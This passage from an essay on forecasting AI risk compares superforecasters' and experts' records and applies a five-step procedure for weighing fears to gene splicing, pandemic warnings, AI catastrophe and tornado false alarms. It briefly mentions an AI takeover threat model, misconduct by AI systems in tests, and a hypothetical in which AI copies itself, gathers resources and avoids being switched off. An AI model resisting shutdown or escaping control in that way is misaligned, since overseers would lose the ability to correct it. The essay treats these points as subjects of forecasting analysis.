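| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |

On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. But forecasters don't underrate every technology. In the same tournament, they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

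Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This gives some support to sceptics who like the slogan "nothing ever happens", but the rule did badly on AI even though it did well in general.

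More recent forecasts have the same problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

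Todd predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd says it seems to have solved one in September 2026. He has some interest in this conclusion, because he wrote in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But he and others recorded many of the forecasts in advance on a panel run by the institute, which leaves less room for picking convenient ones. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

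People worried about AI have made mistakes in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario. They later revised the figure to about 75 per cent.

In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This surprised them, because three months earlier even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4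 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. They now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

These scores show that most forecasters underrated what AI would be able to do, but not who is right about catastrophe. Someone who correctly predicted how quickly people would buy cars could still have been wrong about how many would die in crashes. In the tournament, participants who did well on the early questions were just as worried about 2100 as those who did badly.

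The lack of a catastrophe so far has not settled the disagreement either. The worried group's 20 per cent risk comes to about 0.3 per cent a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100. That implies a 99 per cent chance of getting from mid-2023 to the end of 2026 without a catastrophe, while the sceptics' estimate implies a chance of almost 100 per cent.

How much a sceptic should change their estimate of the risk in response to AI's rapid progress depends on why they were sceptical. In the 2023 study, both groups already thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. Raising that to 100 per cent would increase their estimate of the risk by only a ninth. A sceptic who expected AI to take centuries to overtake us in everything, leaving people centuries to prepare, has much more to reconsider.

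Feelings about AI are a poor guide to its abilities. Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, argues that people who hate AI tend to assume it is useless and so make bad predictions. Forecasters who dislike doomsayers could make the same mistake.

### A procedure

When an old fear comes up in a new form, a forecaster could go through these steps:

1. **Restate it as a claim with a date and a mechanism.** "Machines will turn on us" can never fail. "By this year, this will cause that much harm in this way" can.
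2. **Count independent sources.** Ten people who read the same book are closer to one source than to ten.
3. **Count only trials in which the harm was possible.** Years before the technology existed don't count.
4. **Take base rates from several classes.** Choose the classes before looking at how the cases turned out.
5. **Update on direct evidence.** Multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio.

The steps are easier to judge on old cases, if we use only what people knew at the time. The two cases below ended differently. Anyone choosing numbers for them now already knows how they turned out, so the cases illustrate the procedure but can't validate it.

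### Gene splicing in 1974

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and on joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that they had very little evidence of the danger.

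A forecaster assessing the fear of gene splicing in 1974 would have done better to ignore its resemblance to older fears and write down a specific prediction, such as "by 1984, bacteria carrying spliced genes will escape from a laboratory and give people cancer or an untreatable infection." The resemblance was easy to see. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, invoked Dr Frankenstein when he opposed a new laboratory at Harvard.

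Eleven people signed the letter, but one committee wrote it, so it counts as roughly one source. It was a good source because the signatories understood the technique and were asking for limits on their own research. The technique had also had few trials. Scientists first joined DNA from different species in 1972, and two years without an accident in a handful of laboratories were hardly any evidence of safety.

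Laboratory accidents supply one base rate. Researchers had recorded thousands of infections among laboratory workers, and few had spread to anyone else. But in 1973 a worker at a London laboratory caught smallpox, and two people outside the laboratory died of it. Another comparison is the millions of people who had received early polio vaccines containing live SV40. They had shown no obvious rise in cancer, although many cancers take decades to appear. From this evidence, a forecaster might have given the claim a probability of 1 per cent or less, with little confidence in the figure.

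Direct evidence was easy to collect. In 1975 researchers reported that when volunteers swallowed the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it disappeared from their guts within days. Later tests on mice found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California had replaced most of the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government relaxed its own rules from the late 1970s, and by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

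The feared epidemic never came, and the tests suggest that most of this work would not have caused one even without precautions. Someone who dismissed the letter as another Frankenstein story would have been right about the outcome, but could not have told Berg whether his experiment was safe.

### Pandemic warnings in 2019

By 2019 people had heard many warnings about pandemics. The United States had a swine flu scare in 1976. SARS followed in 2003 and killed 774 people. In 2005 a United Nations official said that a pandemic arising from bird flu could kill between 5 million and 150 million people, but the strain had caused fewer than 500 known deaths by 2019. The swine flu of 2009 did become a pandemic, but it was mild, and critics accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating. MERS appeared in 2012 and had killed fewer than 1,000 people by 2019.

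In September 2019 an international panel on preparedness warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. A reader tired of such warnings might have remembered the previous five and stopped reading.

A more modest claim, that a new respiratory virus will kill at least a million people before 2030, is easier to test. The mechanism was well understood, since viruses regularly pass from animals to humans. The warnings mostly relied on the same research, so it doesn't matter much how many there were. Such a virus could have emerged at any time, so every year counted as a trial.

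One base rate comes from the pandemics of 1889, 1918, 1957 and 1968, each of which killed about a million people or more. Four in 130 years is a chance of about 3 per cent a year, or 27 per cent in a decade.

The failed alarms give another estimate. None of the five led to a million deaths, so Laplace's rule gives the next alarm a one in seven chance of doing so. That sounds reassuring until we ask how many more alarms to expect. If the coming decade brought three, and we updated after each failure, the chance that all three would fail was

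6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 = 2/3.

Even the record of false alarms therefore implied a one in three chance of a major pandemic within the decade. That record may also have understated the risk, because SARS wasn't clearly a false alarm. Health workers stopped it by finding and isolating patients.

Covid-19 appeared a few months after the panel's warning. A single event can't show that 27 or 33 per cent was the right forecast, since events given a 5 per cent chance also happen sometimes. But the listener's reasoning was already wrong before the pandemic, because they had treated failed warnings about particular viruses as evidence that no virus would ever be bad enough.

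### The same steps for AI

For AI, the claim could be the one in the 2023 study, that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The mechanism is that a very capable system pursues goals nobody intended and people can't stop it. The number of independent sources is modest, because so many of those who gave the warning had read one another's work. Most of the disagreement comes in the later steps.

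Suppose a sceptic starts from prophecies and earlier technologies, and puts the probability that the danger is real at 0.1 per cent. A worried person gives a lot of weight to encounters between unequal species, and starts at 20 per cent. They also disagree about when the danger became possible, so the sceptic counts years without a catastrophe from 1956 and the worried person from 2023. If a real danger means a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, those years multiply the sceptic's odds by 0.49 and the worried person's by 0.97. The sceptic thinks the recent misconduct of AI systems in tests doubles the odds, and the worried person thinks it multiplies them by five.

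| Input | Sceptic | Worried person | Sceptic's result after adopting the worried person's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.1 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Quiet years | × 0.49 | × 0.97 | 0.19 per cent |
| Behaviour of AI systems | × 2 | × 5 | 0.24 per cent |
| **Result** | **0.1 per cent** | **55 per cent** | |

With these invented inputs, the starting probability accounts for nearly all of the gap between the sceptic and the worried person. If the sceptic accepted everything the worried person said about quiet years and misbehaving models, the sceptic's estimate would still be below half a per cent.

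Different inputs would give different results, but the real participants were in a similar position. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to imagine that, by 2030, METR or a similar group finds that AI systems can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. The median sceptic would then raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, still far below the worried group's estimate. Of all the questions the researchers tried, this was the best at bringing the two sides together, but they expected its answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

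The starting probabilities therefore need the most scrutiny. A record of failed warnings can't justify the sceptic's 0.1 per cent by itself, because Laplace's rule would require about 1,000 separate failures, and nobody has a list of comparable warnings nearly that long. Humanity's survival for some 3,000 centuries adds little support, because AI didn't exist in almost all of those centuries, so they fail the third step.

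To get as low as 0.1 per cent, the sceptic needs reasons to think AI in particular is safe. The sceptics in the study argued that most possible goals don't require killing everybody, that people would react to early signs of danger, and that even a very clever machine would struggle to hunt down every human on Earth.

History doesn't support the worried person's 20 per cent any better. A base rate from extinct mammals is far too high if being able to design and test AI makes us much safer than the mammoths were. To defend using that base rate, the worried person has to explain why that ability doesn't make us much safer, and the explanation will be about AI rather than past extinctions.

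### Small risks and expensive precautions

Deciding how likely a disaster is doesn't settle what to do about it. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic gave a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period this century. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of at least 48 million lives, nearly seven times the reported death toll of Covid-19. One sceptic said that a 1 per cent chance and a 25 per cent chance of such a disaster should lead to the same policy, because both are easily "too damn high".

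That is right only for precautions that do little harm. Suppose a long halt to AI development would remove a tenth of the risk but delay medicines that would have saved 20 million people. At a 25 per cent risk, the halt would save an expected 120 million lives and would clearly be worth it. At 1 per cent, it would save fewer than 5 million and do more harm than good, unless we also count the future generations who would never live.

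On this reckoning, very small probabilities justify very little. The lowest forecast from a sceptic was 0.0000001 per cent. At that probability, the expected loss from everyone dying is eight people, and a government could save more lives by improving a few road junctions. Someone who wants to dismiss precautions altogether needs a probability closer to this one than to 1 per cent.

Missing a real danger can cost far more than a false alarm. The unnecessary swine flu programme of 1976 cost about $225 million, a tiny fraction of what Covid-19 cost. But a low threshold for warning produces more false alarms, and their costs add up. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year.

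### Do people stop listening?

False alarms might also do harm by teaching people to ignore the next warning. American tornado warnings are a good place to look for this effect, because about three-quarters of them are false and the share varies from place to place.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, which is a fairly typical difference between areas. This is an indirect test, since casualty figures don't show whether people heard a warning and ignored it.

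Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done during recent storms. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, yet their estimates of how often false alarms occurred were no higher than other people's. They may have picked up local habits without noticing why, or the counties may have differed in some other way.

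Later surveys found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false tornado warnings in a county did not predict whether people sheltered or took other precautions. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because they paid more attention to all warnings. But nearly all the respondents lived with many false alarms, and for about 30 per cent, every warning in their county over the previous five years had been false. The survey included so few people from places with reliable warnings that it may not be able to show what difference reliable warnings would make.

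The cry-wolf effect is plausible but unproven, and its size is very uncertain. It should be easier to detect with tornadoes than with AI, because people learn within an hour or so whether a tornado came. People can't check a warning about 2100 for decades, which may make them less likely to feel that it has failed, or less likely to take it seriously at all.

Raising the threshold for a warning has drawbacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that when American forecasters did this without becoming more skilful, they gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and left people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter found that shorter notice and more false alarms led to about the same number of deaths, so forecasters could not save lives simply by trading one for the other.

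More precise warnings can reduce the harm from false alarms without that tradeoff. In 2007 the National Weather Service began warning only the area in a storm's path instead of whole counties, so fewer people took shelter unnecessarily. A researcher worried about AI could do something similar by naming the ability they fear, the kind of system likely to have it, and the test result that would make them withdraw the warning.
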